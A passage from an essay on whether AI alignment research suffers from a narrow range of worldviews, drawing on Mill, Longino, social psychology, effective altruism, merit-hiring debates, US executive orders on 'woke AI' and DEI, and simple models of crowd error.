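John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument in *Of the Liberty of Thought and Discussion*, a chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought a student of geometry can learn the truth from the proof alone, because there is nothing to say for the other side. But in morals, politics and religion, most of the case for an opinion consists of answers to the case against it, so people who can't state the opposing reasons have no ground for preferring their own. Mill also thought people must hear those reasons "from persons who actually believe them" and will put them as persuasively as possible, because it isn't enough to hear them from one's own teachers with the refutations attached.

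Worldview matters little to some alignment questions, such as whether a piece of training code has a bug, but it matters more to others, such as whether a chatbot should comfort a grieving user with a falsehood.

Mill accepted that people will rightly stop disputing more and more questions as knowledge grows, so agreement isn't itself a sign of failure. He also said that where no real opponents remain, people should invent them and give them the best arguments a devil's advocate can find. Most moral theories still have plenty of opponents, so a lab usually can't cite this advice to justify having an employee play the critic.

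The philosopher Helen Longino extends the argument to science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge*, she holds that data support a hypothesis only with the help of background assumptions. For example, if people prefer a chatbot's new answers to its old ones, that is evidence of better alignment with human values only if people's preferences are a good guide to their values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) attributes this assumption to most alignment work and rejects it. Longino argues that researchers eventually reach assumptions for which nobody has evidence, and that the only check on those is criticism from people who don't share them.

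Longino therefore attributes objectivity to communities, which must meet four conditions. They need recognised places for criticism, such as journals. Their members' beliefs must shift over time in response to that criticism. They need public standards for judging arguments. Finally, they need "tempered equality" of intellectual authority, which means that every perspective starts with a claim to be heard but can lose equal standing if its holders won't engage with criticism. Rolin (2021) notes that Longino also considers a diversity of perspectives necessary.

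A lab can't meet these conditions through varied hiring alone. If a company keeps its reasons for a moral rule secret, outsiders can't judge them, however varied the people who wrote the rule. And a dissenter on staff achieves little if colleagues never change their minds.

### Political uniformity in social psychology

The fullest case study of a field with one outlook is *Political diversity will improve social psychological science* (2015), by Duarte, Crawford and colleagues. In the surveys they cite, 84% of American psychology professors called themselves liberal and 8% conservative, while conservatives outnumbered liberals about two to one among Americans generally. In 2011 Jonathan Haidt, a co-author, asked roughly 1,000 people at a social psychology conference for a show of hands and counted three conservatives. Other conservatives may have kept their hands down, which would also be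 worrying.

Duarte and colleagues argue that this uniformity lets researchers' political values influence their measurements. One study of the "denial of environmental realities" classed people as deniers partly for agreeing that the Earth has plenty of resources if humans learn to develop them. That is a vague opinion, so agreeing with it can't be denying a fact.

Uniformity also affects which questions researchers ask. Since the 1930s, social psychologists had claimed with little evidence that stereotypes are inaccurate. Clark McCauley, one of the field's few openly conservative members, began testing the claim rigorously. Duarte and colleagues report that dozens of later studies found many stereotypes to be accurate.

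Their last worry is that researchers misdescribe people they dislike. An earlier study had found that people who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism favoured mandatory Christian school prayer over mandatory Muslim prayer, while low scorers opposed both, which made the low scorers look more consistent. When Crawford repeated the comparison with voluntary prayer, the low scorers showed a bias too, in favour of Muslim prayer.

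Duarte and colleagues argue that a field corrects errors more slowly when hardly anybody has a motive to look for them. They do not think that most studies are wrong, even on political subjects, and they consider the political imbalance harmless in many areas of psychology. They also name liberals who do fair work on charged topics. According to Heterodox Academy, most of the 33 published commentaries on the article were supportive, which suggests the field was more open to this criticism than its politics would imply.

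*Datasets from a research project examining the role of politics* describes a later, more systematic test for bias. Thousands of independent raters judged whether research abstracts portrayed conservatives more negatively than liberals and focused more on explaining conservatives. Both differences appeared, but they were smaller than scientists had predicted.

AE Studio's survey found almost no conservatives among alignment researchers, which suggests a comparison with social psychology. The comparison should hold best for moral and political questions, such as how a chatbot discusses abortion, and hardly at all for whether a method of reading a network's internal states works. Duarte and colleagues recommend a "turnabout test", in which researchers imagine the same study with the politics reversed. If a lab's test of moral reasoning marks down any answer that puts obedience to parents above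 personal fulfilment, the staff could ask whether they would accept a test that marked down the opposite. Even a lab whose staff share a worldview can do this, but someone must first suspect that the test is biased.

### Selecting for agreement

Carla Zoe Cremer made a similar argument about effective altruism in *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists*, drawing on her experience of the movement from 2015 to 2020. Effective altruists like working with people who share their values, which the title calls "value alignment", because colleagues who agree on the goal needn't keep debating it. Cremer accepts that this saves time but thinks it weakens the movement's ability to notice mistakes.

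In her account, organisations hire and fund people who share the movement's outlook. These people hold some assumptions without recognising them and others without having properly examined them. The movement prizes intelligence, so members who question a basic belief risk looking slow, and many keep quiet or leave. Outside critics have little influence because members spend time on a criticism only if an insider finds it plausible. The leaders then choose the next round of staff and grantees. None of this requires bad faith. Members may argue constantly about small things, which reassures them that the group is self-critical.

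Cremer's best evidence concerns moral theory. In a 2019 survey, 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong, and 3% favoured deontology, which holds that some duties bind people whatever the outcome. Among professional philosophers, 23% leaned towards consequentialism and 25% towards deontology. Because philosophers remain divided, effective altruists' agreement seems more likely to come from who joins the movement and what they all read than from their being right, though Cremer says they might be.

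Some of that selection is a matter of definition. The philosopher Amy Berg, in *Effective Altruism*, points out that some definitions of the movement exclude people who want to do good but see no duty to maximise impartial good, meaning good counted without favouring anyone. Under those definitions, a consequentialist majority is unsurprising and is poor evidence of groupthink, though the members could still all share the same mistakes. *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, a later critique from inside the movement, contends that in practice the phrase means accepting a package of philosophical, political and methodological views.

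Cremer admits that her evidence about stifled criticism is mostly personal impression. One commenter replied that preventing extinction is good on almost any moral theory, so people who work on it can behave like an interest group, which gains from agreement. The commenter conceded that a group deciding humanity's future should be far more diverse. An AI company that writes moral rules for hundreds of millions of people falls somewhere between these two cases, and the interest-group defence doesn't cover writing those rules.

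Members of the AI safety community have raised similar worries about what newcomers read. Many start with Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays, and even those who reject parts of these works may keep thinking in terms of their scenarios. Physics students also learn a canon, but it has held up in experiments. Some programmes have struggled to recruit from a wider range of academic fields, partly because people without a background in mathematics or machine learning get the impression that technical alignment isn't for them. However, many leading researchers know Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's views and accept only some of them.

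### The philosophy inside alignment research

In a 2020 talk, *AI alignment, philosophical pluralism, and the relevance of non-Western philosophy*, Tan Zhi Xuan, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued that alignment research draws on a small part of philosophy. Xuan said researchers tended to picture knowledge as weights in a neural network, to expect machines to learn more from data than by reasoning, and to model people as driven by rewards. They also equated rationality with maximising expected value, and ethics with good outcomes. Xuan attributed some of these habits to the success of deep learning and others to economics and effective altruism.

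Xuan argued that a wider search might turn up ideas that Western-educated researchers would otherwise never meet, and would guard against the chance that their favoured moral theory is wrong. It could also win support from people with other values, and would respect their right to choose their own ideals. Xuan's best example contrasts Confucian thought with the view of game theorists, who treat social norms as tools that help people with existing preferences to coordinate. On one reading of Confucius, the norms come first, because without conventions of greeting or mourning nobody could express reverence. If that is right, it is a mistake for a system to start by learning each individual's wishes and then adding them up.

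Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that this would be a serious problem if alignment meant defining the good and telling a machine to maximise it. Shah thinks alignment means getting a system to carry out a particular task as the person intended, while markets, governments and public pressure determine which tasks it gets. The field's tools also do not require consequentialism, since a reward can depend on the actions a system takes and so can penalise a lie whatever its consequences. Xuan answered that understanding what people intend takes common sense, much of which is moral.

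For general-purpose assistants, developments since 2020 support Xuan's argument. Users ask these assistants for help with almost anything, so developers' written rules have to cover moral questions. Shah's reply still holds for research such as detecting whether a model deceives its operators. Another commenter doubted that any existing tradition, Western or otherwise, contains ready solutions to technical alignment problems. By 2024 more researchers were trying to build a range of values into AI, but Atoosa Kasirzadeh observed in the talk *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* that their papers paid little attention to safety.

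In "AI safety on whose terms?", a 2023 editorial in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson asked who gets to define safety. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), they argued that a technical agenda can't settle how companies should answer for their systems or how society should govern them. They wanted AI safety to consider wider social effects and the values of many groups. The British government's taskforce on frontier AI is an example of the problem. The Edinburgh Futures Institute criticised it for treating safety as a matter of technical evaluations and recruiting technical experts to carry them out. A team recruited on that basis is unlikely to question this definition of safety.

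Some critics think the broader definition of AI safety muddles separate problems. In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the venture capitalist Mike Solana called it absurd to put human extinction in the same category as who appears in AI-generated pictures. Separate problems often need separate experts, but deciding who at a company may overrule a failed safety test is a question about institutions, even when the test concerns extinction.

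Safety groups also resemble each other politically. Leicht, in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* (2025), attributes this to a few funders, shared recruitment channels and organisations copying each other's successful designs. Some groups took a risk by backing SB 1047, a California bill to regulate advanced AI. When it failed, most other groups suffered too, because outsiders saw them as one movement. Leicht would like some groups to argue for safety as Christian conservatives protecting creation, and others as allies of workers who might lose their jobs.

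This argument is about political influence, and a policy isn't wiser just because several parties can promote it. But Leicht also insists that the new groups must be sincere, much as Mill insisted on opponents who believe what they argue. A sincere Christian conservative might reject parts of the existing safety agenda, and that could improve the agenda's ideas as well as its prospects in Congress.

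### What an assistant owes a user's family

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to help him take a job abroad. His widowed mother is growing frail and expects him to look after her. He also wants the assistant to write her a message saying he will be back in a year, though he plans to stay for good.

A consequentialist would ask how the choice affects everyone. The mother's loneliness would count as much as the son's career, and a kind lie would be acceptable if it did more good than harm. But assistants will apply the same rule in millions of conversations, so the consequentialist would also worry about how routinely writing such lies would affect trust.

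A Confucian would begin with the man's relationship to his mother. Caring for her is part of being a good son, and he can't simply trade it against a higher salary. The assistant should help him live up to that role, and breaking the news respectfully matters in itself.

Catholic natural-law thinkers derive duties from the goods that human nature is directed towards. In the mainstream version, lying is wrong whatever good it does, so the assistant must not write the message. The son must honour his mother and help her in old age, but he may leave home for a good reason, such as supporting his own children.

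For a liberal, the decision belongs to the son, and the assistant shouldn't lecture him about it. But his mother is an adult with her own life to plan, which she can't do on false information.

All four might refuse to write the lie, so a test that checked only for refusal would show no disagreement. But they would disagree about whether the assistant should bring up the mother's care when the son hasn't asked. A company that tells its assistant to serve the user unless he would harm someone has largely sided with the liberal, because a neglected duty may not count as a harm. If the company also trains the assistant on users' ratings, the training can include the son's opinion of the answer without his mother's.

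*The Polymathics of AI Ethics* (Venegas Obando, 2025) makes a similar comparison using the example of a lost wallet. Kant, the Confucian philosopher Mengzi and the Daoists reason about it quite differently. Members of each tradition also disagree with one another, so one Confucian can't speak for the whole tradition.

### Two panels

If the company asked a panel to write its rule on families, it could appoint three women and three men of five different races who all studied under the same utilitarian professor. (Utilitarians are consequentialists who judge outcomes by total well-being.) Or it could appoint four middle-aged Korean men: a consequentialist, a Confucian, a Catholic and a liberal.

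The six utilitarians would probably be good at noticing who is affected. One of the women might point out that when a son leaves, a sister or his wife often takes over the care. A member whose own parents live overseas might know how easily one year away becomes ten. But they would put all these facts into the same calculation. They might mention that other people believe a lie can be wrong even when it works, or that a son's duty is more than a downside to weigh, but none of them would defend either belief.

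The four men would argue about those things, perhaps for weeks. Yet they could finish the rule without asking who will look after the mother. Each of their theories can take account of a sister who gives up her job to do it, but only if one of the men thinks of her. The liberal could then call the arrangement unfair, and the consequentialist could count her losses.

Defenders of worldview diversity would say that the men's mistake is easier to fix. The men could learn about the sister by interviewing a few carers, but reading Confucius won't give the utilitarians a colleague who believes in filial duty. This is right if the men think to hold the interviews, and standpoint theorists doubt that they would. The four men would probably be the better panel for drafting a general moral rule, while the six utilitarians would be more useful for finding where the assistant fails real families.

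### Where worldviews come from, and who gains

Identity and belief are harder to separate in practice than in the panels. *Why Has Personality Psychology Played an Outsized Role in the Credibility Revolution?* argues that who does the research affects what gets studied, because researchers bring their experiences to their own work and to their criticism of others' work. Cremer also thinks that a group uniform in gender, race and education is probably uniform in its thinking. Duarte and colleagues grant that demographic diversity can bring viewpoint diversity, but suggest that a field that wants viewpoint diversity may do better to pursue it directly.

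Hiring for varied worldviews is difficult. A lab can easily count the women it employs, but job applications rarely show whether someone believes in, say, natural law. In many countries employers may not choose staff by religion, and if they rewarded unusual opinions, applicants would learn to profess them. A lab could more easily recruit people whose work calls for a different outlook, such as theologians or labour lawyers, or consult outside religious and philosophical groups.

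A more suspicious reply is that "viewpoint diversity" lets the people in charge look open-minded while they stay in charge. A board of wealthy men could add another wealthy man with different politics and claim to have solved the problem. Psychologists have had a similar dispute. Hommel (2024), in *Dealing With Diversity in Psychology*, responded to a paper on racial inequality in psychological research by objecting that diversity has many dimensions besides race. Stanovich (2024), in *Toward a Psychology of Ideas Rather Than Demographics*, warned that the public won't value a science whose practitioners care more about matching the population than about ideas. Both articles belong to a collection connected with a no-confidence vote in the journal's editor, so readers had reason to see a struggle over power as well as a debate about knowledge.

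The suspicion may be justified in particular cases, but the argument could be correct even if some people use it for bad reasons. Changing the demographics of a staff can also leave the same people in power, as Táíwò's work on elite capture suggests. Longino's conditions offer a better test. If the new member's objections never change a decision, the appointment was for show, whichever kind of diversity it was meant to add.

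### Which worldviews merit a place

No panel can include everyone, and few people would want an astrologer or a white supremacist on one. Mill would defend their right to speak, but that right doesn't entitle them to a seat on the panel, much less a vote.

The philosopher Miriam Solomon argues that a scientific community shouldn't drop a theory that explains evidence no rival can explain, even if the rivals do better overall. This gives labs a fairly clear standard for factual questions, such as whether to drop an unfashionable theory of how models learn. Moral theories don't make predictions in the same way, so a lab would need other grounds for deciding which of them to keep.

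One criterion for including a worldview is whether it would change the answer. A Confucian adds a lot to a discussion of ageing parents but perhaps nothing to one about chip security. Another criterion is how many of the people who will live under the rule hold the worldview. This favours Catholicism and Islam over philosophers' private theories. But popularity can't be decisive, since opponents of slavery were once a small minority. Longino's tempered equality would exclude people who won't answer criticism. It would arguably also exclude white supremacists, because they deny some fellow members any standing to criticise.

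These tests favor people who regard moral questions as open to argument, which is itself a fairly liberal attitude. A believer who thinks God has settled a question may answer every objection patiently and never treat the matter as undecided. By Longino's standard, that person has engaged with criticism and should still be included. A lab that wants only members who might change their minds is applying a stricter rule, and it should publish that rule so that the people it turns away can dispute it.

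## The view that a homogeneous field loses little

Many people in technology doubt the assumption, shared by standpoint theorists and defenders of worldview diversity, that a field's results depend heavily on who works in it. A narrow set of engineers, scientists and hobbyists developed radio and the computer, but farmers and architects still got machines that suited them because companies wanted their money and found out what they needed. Doubters add that engineers aren't so different from other people, and that a language model learns from text by millions of writers with all sorts of outlooks.

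The comparison with radio holds for some AI products, such as a tool that transcribes speech. It is weaker for a general assistant, because its developers train it to follow moral rules they wrote. A farmer can see that a radio is too heavy and buy another, but she may never learn that a chatbot's advice about her marriage came from a rule she would reject. The doubters also have arguments that don't depend on this comparison.

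### Where an idea comes from

A mathematician can check a proof without knowing who wrote it. Similarly, if thirty men from one university report that a training method makes models lie less, other researchers can test the method on their own models. If it works, the men's backgrounds don't count against it.

Philosophers express this by distinguishing the context of discovery, which is how people come up with an idea, from the context of justification, which is how well the idea stands up to testing. Aufrecht's *Values in Science* (2010) credits Hans Reichenbach with coining the distinction in 1938, but the underlying thought is older. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, the view that an idea's merit doesn't depend on its origin spread in the nineteenth century, as more philosophers came to think that scientists should test a hypothesis by checking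 its consequences against observation.

The rule is also morally appealing. It protects women and foreigners from having their findings dismissed because of who they are, and critics of AI labs can hardly keep that protection while dismissing findings because white men made them.

But researchers can only test hypotheses that someone has thought of. The team behind the welfare-fraud model tested it carefully but never checked whether it was flagging evicted people, because nobody had thought to. The nineteenth-century philosopher William Whewell distinguished the "happy thought" behind a discovery from its later development and testing. He held that no method can produce such thoughts and that they come only to a prepared mind. Whewell was thinking of genius rather than social background, but what people have lived through and read surely helps prepare them.

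The distinction also gives the doubters less support than they need. Leplin, another philosopher, points out that it concerns the approval an idea deserves, and that scientists' actual judgements belong to the context of discovery, along with the idea's origin. So a person can accept that only evidence should count and still suspect that thirty similar reviewers will misjudge it. Some philosophers reject the distinction altogether. Arabatzis, in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, argues that the two contexts can't be separated, and Schickore, in *Genres of justification*, reports that philosophers still disagree about whether the distinction is useful.

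Doubters can answer that someone will eventually think of the missing hypothesis, perhaps at a rival lab or after users complain. This is most plausible where failures are obvious and customers can leave, and less plausible for people such as welfare claimants, who can't switch to another welfare office.

### Kuhn on the value of agreement

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) contains the classic argument that scientists benefit from shared assumptions. Kuhn thought that a mature science depends on a paradigm, an achievement so impressive that researchers take it as their model of which problems to work on and what a solution looks like. Electrical researchers in the early eighteenth century had no paradigm. They had almost as many theories as there were important experimenters, and each experimenter had to argue for his own, starting with the basics. After most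 of them accepted Benjamin Franklin's theory, they could stop arguing about the basics and do more detailed work. Kuhn called this kind of work normal science and compared it to solving puzzles.

Kuhn argued that agreement also helps scientists find their mistakes. A strange result stands out only to someone who knows precisely what to expect, so people who work within a paradigm are well placed to discover where it fails.

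Many alignment researchers describe their field as "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that it lacks an agreed framework, as the study of electricity did before Franklin. It is also small. If the 1,100 full-time workers McAleese counted across AI safety in 2025 split evenly among 20 approaches, each would have 55 people. On Kuhn's view, recruiting people who reject the field's few common assumptions could prolong the pre-paradigmatic stage.

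The best reply to this view is that agreement helps when researchers reach it by explaining results. Franklin's theory won people over because it explained results that its rivals couldn't. Researchers who agree because they all read the same books before they were hired may feel as settled as Franklin's followers without having explained anything.

Kuhn himself thought science needed some variety. He observed that the people who invent a new paradigm are almost always very young or new to the field. In a 1969 postscript, he added that scientists who share standards such as accuracy and simplicity will apply them differently, which helps the community by spreading its risk. If they all abandoned a theory at the first strange result, no theory would last long enough to be developed, and if none ever did, the field would never change.

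Kuhn's argument is therefore a good reason for alignment researchers to share some methods, such as a standard way to measure deception. It is no reason for them to share a gender or nationality, because people from anywhere can learn to work within a paradigm. It also gives little support to uniform moral views, since no achievement comparable to Franklin's work on electricity has settled moral questions such as what an assistant owes a user's mother.

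### Disagreement under a deadline

Some people in AI safety expect systems that outperform humans at most work within a few years, and think there is no time to keep reopening basic questions. Suppose a team has six weeks to test a new model before its release. One member thinks the team should study discrimination instead of bioweapons, and another thinks the company shouldn't build the model at all. The team might spend three weeks deciding what to test. Colleagues might also stop sharing sensitive results with someone who hopes the project fails.

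Such disagreements can divide a company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and 2021, partly because they disagreed with its leadership about safety. OpenAI lost some of its best researchers, but the split produced a second leading lab with different views, so it isn't clear that the field was worse off.

This argument counts against varied worldviews much more than against varied identities. A Nigerian woman who shares the team's aims won't delay the team by arguing about them. President Trump made a broader claim in an executive order, *Addressing DEI Discrimination by Federal Contractors* (Federal Register, 2026). He claimed that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) activities that treat people differently by race jeopardise collaboration and problem-solving, but the order cites no evidence for this. Researchers have measured some costs of diversity in teams, though these vary with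 the kind of diversity and the task.

Even where disagreement slows work down, a short deadline is a better reason to raise objections early than to avoid them. A day of argument before the six weeks begin could keep the team from running the wrong tests, though repeating it every Monday would waste time. A company can also put people who disagree on separate teams. And some of its decisions are less urgent. Developers repeatedly revise the rules on how a chatbot should discuss abortion, so they have time to hear from people who think the current rules are wrong.

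The deadline is a forecast. If everyone at a lab expects transformative AI within three years, and the lab avoids hiring sceptics because of that deadline, nobody on the staff is likely to challenge the forecast.

### Hiring on merit

The best-known statement of the case for merit came from Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies labelled data to AI developers. He published it on X on 13 June 2024, and UnHerd reported it as an alternative to DEI. In Scale AI's *Meritocracy at Scale*, Wang calls the company's guiding principle in hiring "MEI", for merit, excellence and intelligence. He writes that Scale hires "only the best person for the job" and treats everyone as an individual.

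Wang argues that hiring on merit is both fairer and better for business. He writes that choosing people because they are the "right" race or gender would be racist, sexist and illegal. He attributes Scale's success, including its work for OpenAI and the Defense Department, to hiring the best people. He also denies that merit conflicts with diversity. Since "no group has a monopoly on excellence", he argues, a company that searches widely and selects without bias should end up with people of varied backgrounds and ideas.

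The case is strong for many jobs in AI. If a model has a flaw that could help someone make a weapon, everyone is safer if the engineer most likely to find it gets the job. An applicant who would have done the work better but lost the job because of his race has a real complaint.

McGlauflin (2024), in *Elon Musk and other DEI critics are latching on to 'MEI'*, reports that Musk, the investor Shaun Maguire and Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, praised the statement. Natalie Johnson, a diversity consultant at the firm Paradigm, said much of it matched the goals of people in her profession. Wang's advice to search widely and use objective criteria is standard in diversity programmes.

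The critics doubted that companies hire as objectively as Wang assumes. The sociologist Adia Wingfield said there was no meritocratic past to return to, since many occupations had largely excluded women and people of colour. Lisa Simon, an economist at the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, predicted that employers who drop diversity policies will go back to hiring people who look like themselves.

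McGlauflin also cites 2010 experiments by Emilio Castilla and Stephen Benard, in which people acting as managers in an organisation that promoted itself as a meritocracy favoured men over women who had performed equally well. This is a good reason to distrust an organisation's claim to be a meritocracy, but not an argument against selecting by ability. The experiments concerned rewards for existing employees, and a company could guard against the same bias in hiring by having assessors score work samples without seeing the applicants' names.

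A fair process can still exclude useful people, because measures of merit reflect what a field already values. A lab that impartially ranks applicants by coding tests and papers at leading conferences might never interview a former welfare caseworker. Its staff chose those measures partly because they are good at coding and writing papers themselves and can recognise these skills in others. At MATS, the AI safety fellowship, men and women met the mentors' bar at similar rates in summer 2026, which suggests the mentors applied it fairly evenly but doesn't show whether it was the right bar.

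Wang also wrote that he interviewed every new hire or approved their file himself, at a company with almost a thousand employees. He did not present this as a weakness, and it does keep standards consistent, but any type of talent he tends to overlook will be scarce throughout the company.

A defender of merit-based hiring can reply that if experience of welfare offices helps people build welfare systems, it is a qualification, and the lab should add it to the job description. This seems right. The lab could then hire for relevant experience without giving anyone a job because of race or gender, and most standpoint theorists could accept that. But the current staff will write the job description, and they may not know which experience they lack.

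### The disagreements the field already has

AI researchers disagree about whether AI will kill everyone. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks it almost certainly will if companies build superhuman systems with anything like current methods, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has called such fears absurd. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more, and the rest put it lower.

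Researchers also disagree about when human-level AI will arrive and how to make it safe. Some study how models work internally, and others think the only safe course is to stop building them. The donations that Pho and Waldron examined show OpenAI's staff and its president on opposite sides over regulation. Many of these people came from abroad. The safety community has also been willing to hold unpopular opinions, and gave some of its warnings years before most AI researchers took them seriously.

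This is good evidence against groupthink, but weaker evidence against correlated error. Two researchers can argue for years about whether human-level AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050 while both assume that intelligence is a single scale, or that harms should be compared by adding them up. Their argument will expose mistakes about dates, but not mistakes in the assumptions they share. Cremer made a similar complaint about effective altruists.

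How much the existing disagreement helps depends on the question. AI researchers may well cover the whole range of reasonable opinion on the risk of extinction, but the alignment researchers in AE Studio's survey covered much less of the range on respect for tradition and authority. Recruiting from many countries widens that range only if recruits keep some of the views they grew up with and the selection process doesn't favour those who have dropped them.

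### The order on "woke AI"

In the United States, opposition to diversity programmes has become government policy. The measure most specific to AI is the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which Trump signed on 23 July 2025. At the signing, he said that Americans didn't want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

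The order's requirements apply to what models produce, not to whom companies hire. Federal agencies must buy only large language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars a model from manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". It also bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily see them. A vendor can make such judgements visible enough to comply by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. Companies may still sell models that don't follow these principles to the public.

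The order's first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders when users asked for pictures of them. Those pictures were inaccurate, but the order also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that distort AI. Whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently by race is partly a factual question, so a model that reports the evidence truthfully might seem to break the rule on neutrality. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts this approach with President Biden's earlier order, which warned that AI had reproduced and intensified existing inequities.

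The order is hard to reconcile with the view that a field's makeup hardly matters, because it makes sense only if developers' values can affect a model's answers. A skeptic could say that the problem comes from particular training decisions, which a company can reverse without changing its staff. That may be true of the pictures of Vikings, which users noticed immediately, but a bias that nearly everyone at the company shares would be harder to spot.

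Agencies have since interpreted the order in different ways. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They must ask vendors for basic documents about each model and a way for users to report violations, and they may ask for the results of political bias tests. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles to them where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

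The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, then softened the wording for its own contracts. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to its draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final clause drops the ban on partisan judgements and asks for "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend them at any time. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*).

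The Pentagon has kept closer to the original. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that a 20 October memo called compliance with the White House's directives mandatory and gave buyers contract language they can adapt to each purchase to enforce both principles.

### Diversity programmes at AI companies

The March 2026 order requires federal contractors to promise not to treat people differently by race or ethnicity in recruitment, hiring, promotion, training or mentoring, among other things. A company that breaks the promise can lose its contracts and face a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. The order's definition doesn't mention sex, so the order doesn't cover a mentoring scheme for women, although other discrimination laws still apply.

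On 14 October 2026, a federal judge, Adam Abelson, declined to block the order while a lawsuit against it continues. Wiessner (2026) reports in *US judge won't block Trump order targeting DEI by federal contractors* that Abelson read the order as banning only intentional discrimination that was already illegal. On that reading, a lab with government contracts may still advertise jobs at historically Black universities or remove names from applications. Nineteen states and Washington, DC, are challenging the order in a separate case.

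The large companies had started to cut back their diversity efforts before either order. In January 2025 Meta told employees that it was closing its diversity team and would no longer require managers to consider a diverse set of candidates for each job. The next month Google dropped its targets for hiring people from underrepresented groups. OpenAI replaced a web page about its commitment to diversity with one about "dynamic teams". Later that year Google, Meta and Microsoft stopped publishing their workforce figures.

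Evidence from 2026 covers American employers in general. Human Resources Director's *U.S. boardrooms are rapidly dropping diversity rules* (2026) describes a study in which most of the country's biggest companies had substantially changed their explicit diversity requirements for boards. Hill's *DEI Isn't Dead* (2026) reports that 80% of US organisations remain committed to workplace inclusion. Both can be true, since a company can drop its numerical targets but keep its mentoring schemes, and can easily say in a survey that it is committed.

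Companies that abandoned their diversity programmes did not perform better financially, according to research covered by Colvin (2026) in *Companies that roll back DEI don't perform better financially, study says*. CBS News' *DEI policies brought no financial penalty for companies that kept them* reports that researchers found no detectable reaction from investors or shoppers against companies that kept theirs. These results are evidence against the claim that diversity programmes are a serious drain on business. They are little help in judging whether the programmes improved anyone's research, since such improvements would hardly affect a share price.

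Wang's prediction that hiring on merit will produce varied backgrounds is testable, but the data for testing it are disappearing. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces workplace discrimination law, voted to scrap the demographic reports it had collected from large employers since 1966. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports could push companies to justify discrimination in the name of diversity (Olson, 2026, *Federal civil rights agency EEOC votes to scrap 60-year-old workforce diversity reporting*). AI companies that say they hire purely on merit can still publish their own figures, but if they don't, outsiders will find it harder to check whether their workforces are varied.

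## Mathematical models of when diversity helps a group

Full staff figures from every AI company would not be enough to work out how much a more varied group would improve its research. Economists, mathematicians and philosophers have studied that question with models that represent people as numbers or very simple computer programs, so that they can change one feature of a group while keeping everything else the same. Their results apply to an alignment team only as far as the team resembles the model.

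### The error of a crowd

In the simplest model, several people guess a number and the group adopts their average. Suppose the right answer is 10 and four people guess 6, 8, 13 and 17. Their average is 11, so the group is off by 1 and its squared error is 1. Statisticians square errors so that high and low misses don't cancel out and large misses count for more.

The four members' squared errors are 16, 4, 9 and 49, which average 19.5. The variance of the guesses, meaning their average squared distance from the group's own average of 11, is 18.5. Subtracting 18.5 from 19.5 gives 1, the group's squared error. The same holds for any set of guesses:

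crowd's squared error = members' average squared error − variance of their guesses

This is true because each person's error is the difference between their guess and the group's average, plus the difference between that average and the truth. Squaring this sum and averaging over all the members gives the variance of the guesses plus the group's squared error. The cross term vanishes because differences from an average always add up to zero.

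A group's squared error is therefore never larger than its members' average squared error. But adding people who think differently doesn't always improve the group's guess. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, points out that the average error and the variance both depend on the same guesses, so changing one usually changes the other. If a fifth person joins and guesses 30, the variance rises from 18.5 to about 73, but the average squared error rises from 19.5 to about 96, so the group's squared error rises from 1 to about 23. The group now does worse than three of its five members.

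If the newcomer had guessed 5, the group's average would have been 9.8, with a squared error of 0.04. A guess of 5 is less accurate than the average member's, but it helps because it is too low and the group's guess was too high. So the most useful recruit is someone whose mistakes offset the group's, not necessarily the person who differs from it most, though a lab seldom knows in which direction it is wrong.

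### Correlated error

A lab planning a team needs to know how well the group will do on average over many questions, which depends on how closely its members' errors correlate. The correlation, r, is 0 if one person's error doesn't help predict another's and 1 if their errors always rise and fall together.

Suppose n people are equally accurate, each with an error variance of v, and every pair's errors correlate at r. Adding up their errors gives n variances of v and n(n − 1) covariances of rv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the group's average error, v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m people with independent errors, it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the group is worth:

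m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

| People in the group | Worth at r = 0.05 | Worth at r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 5.0 |

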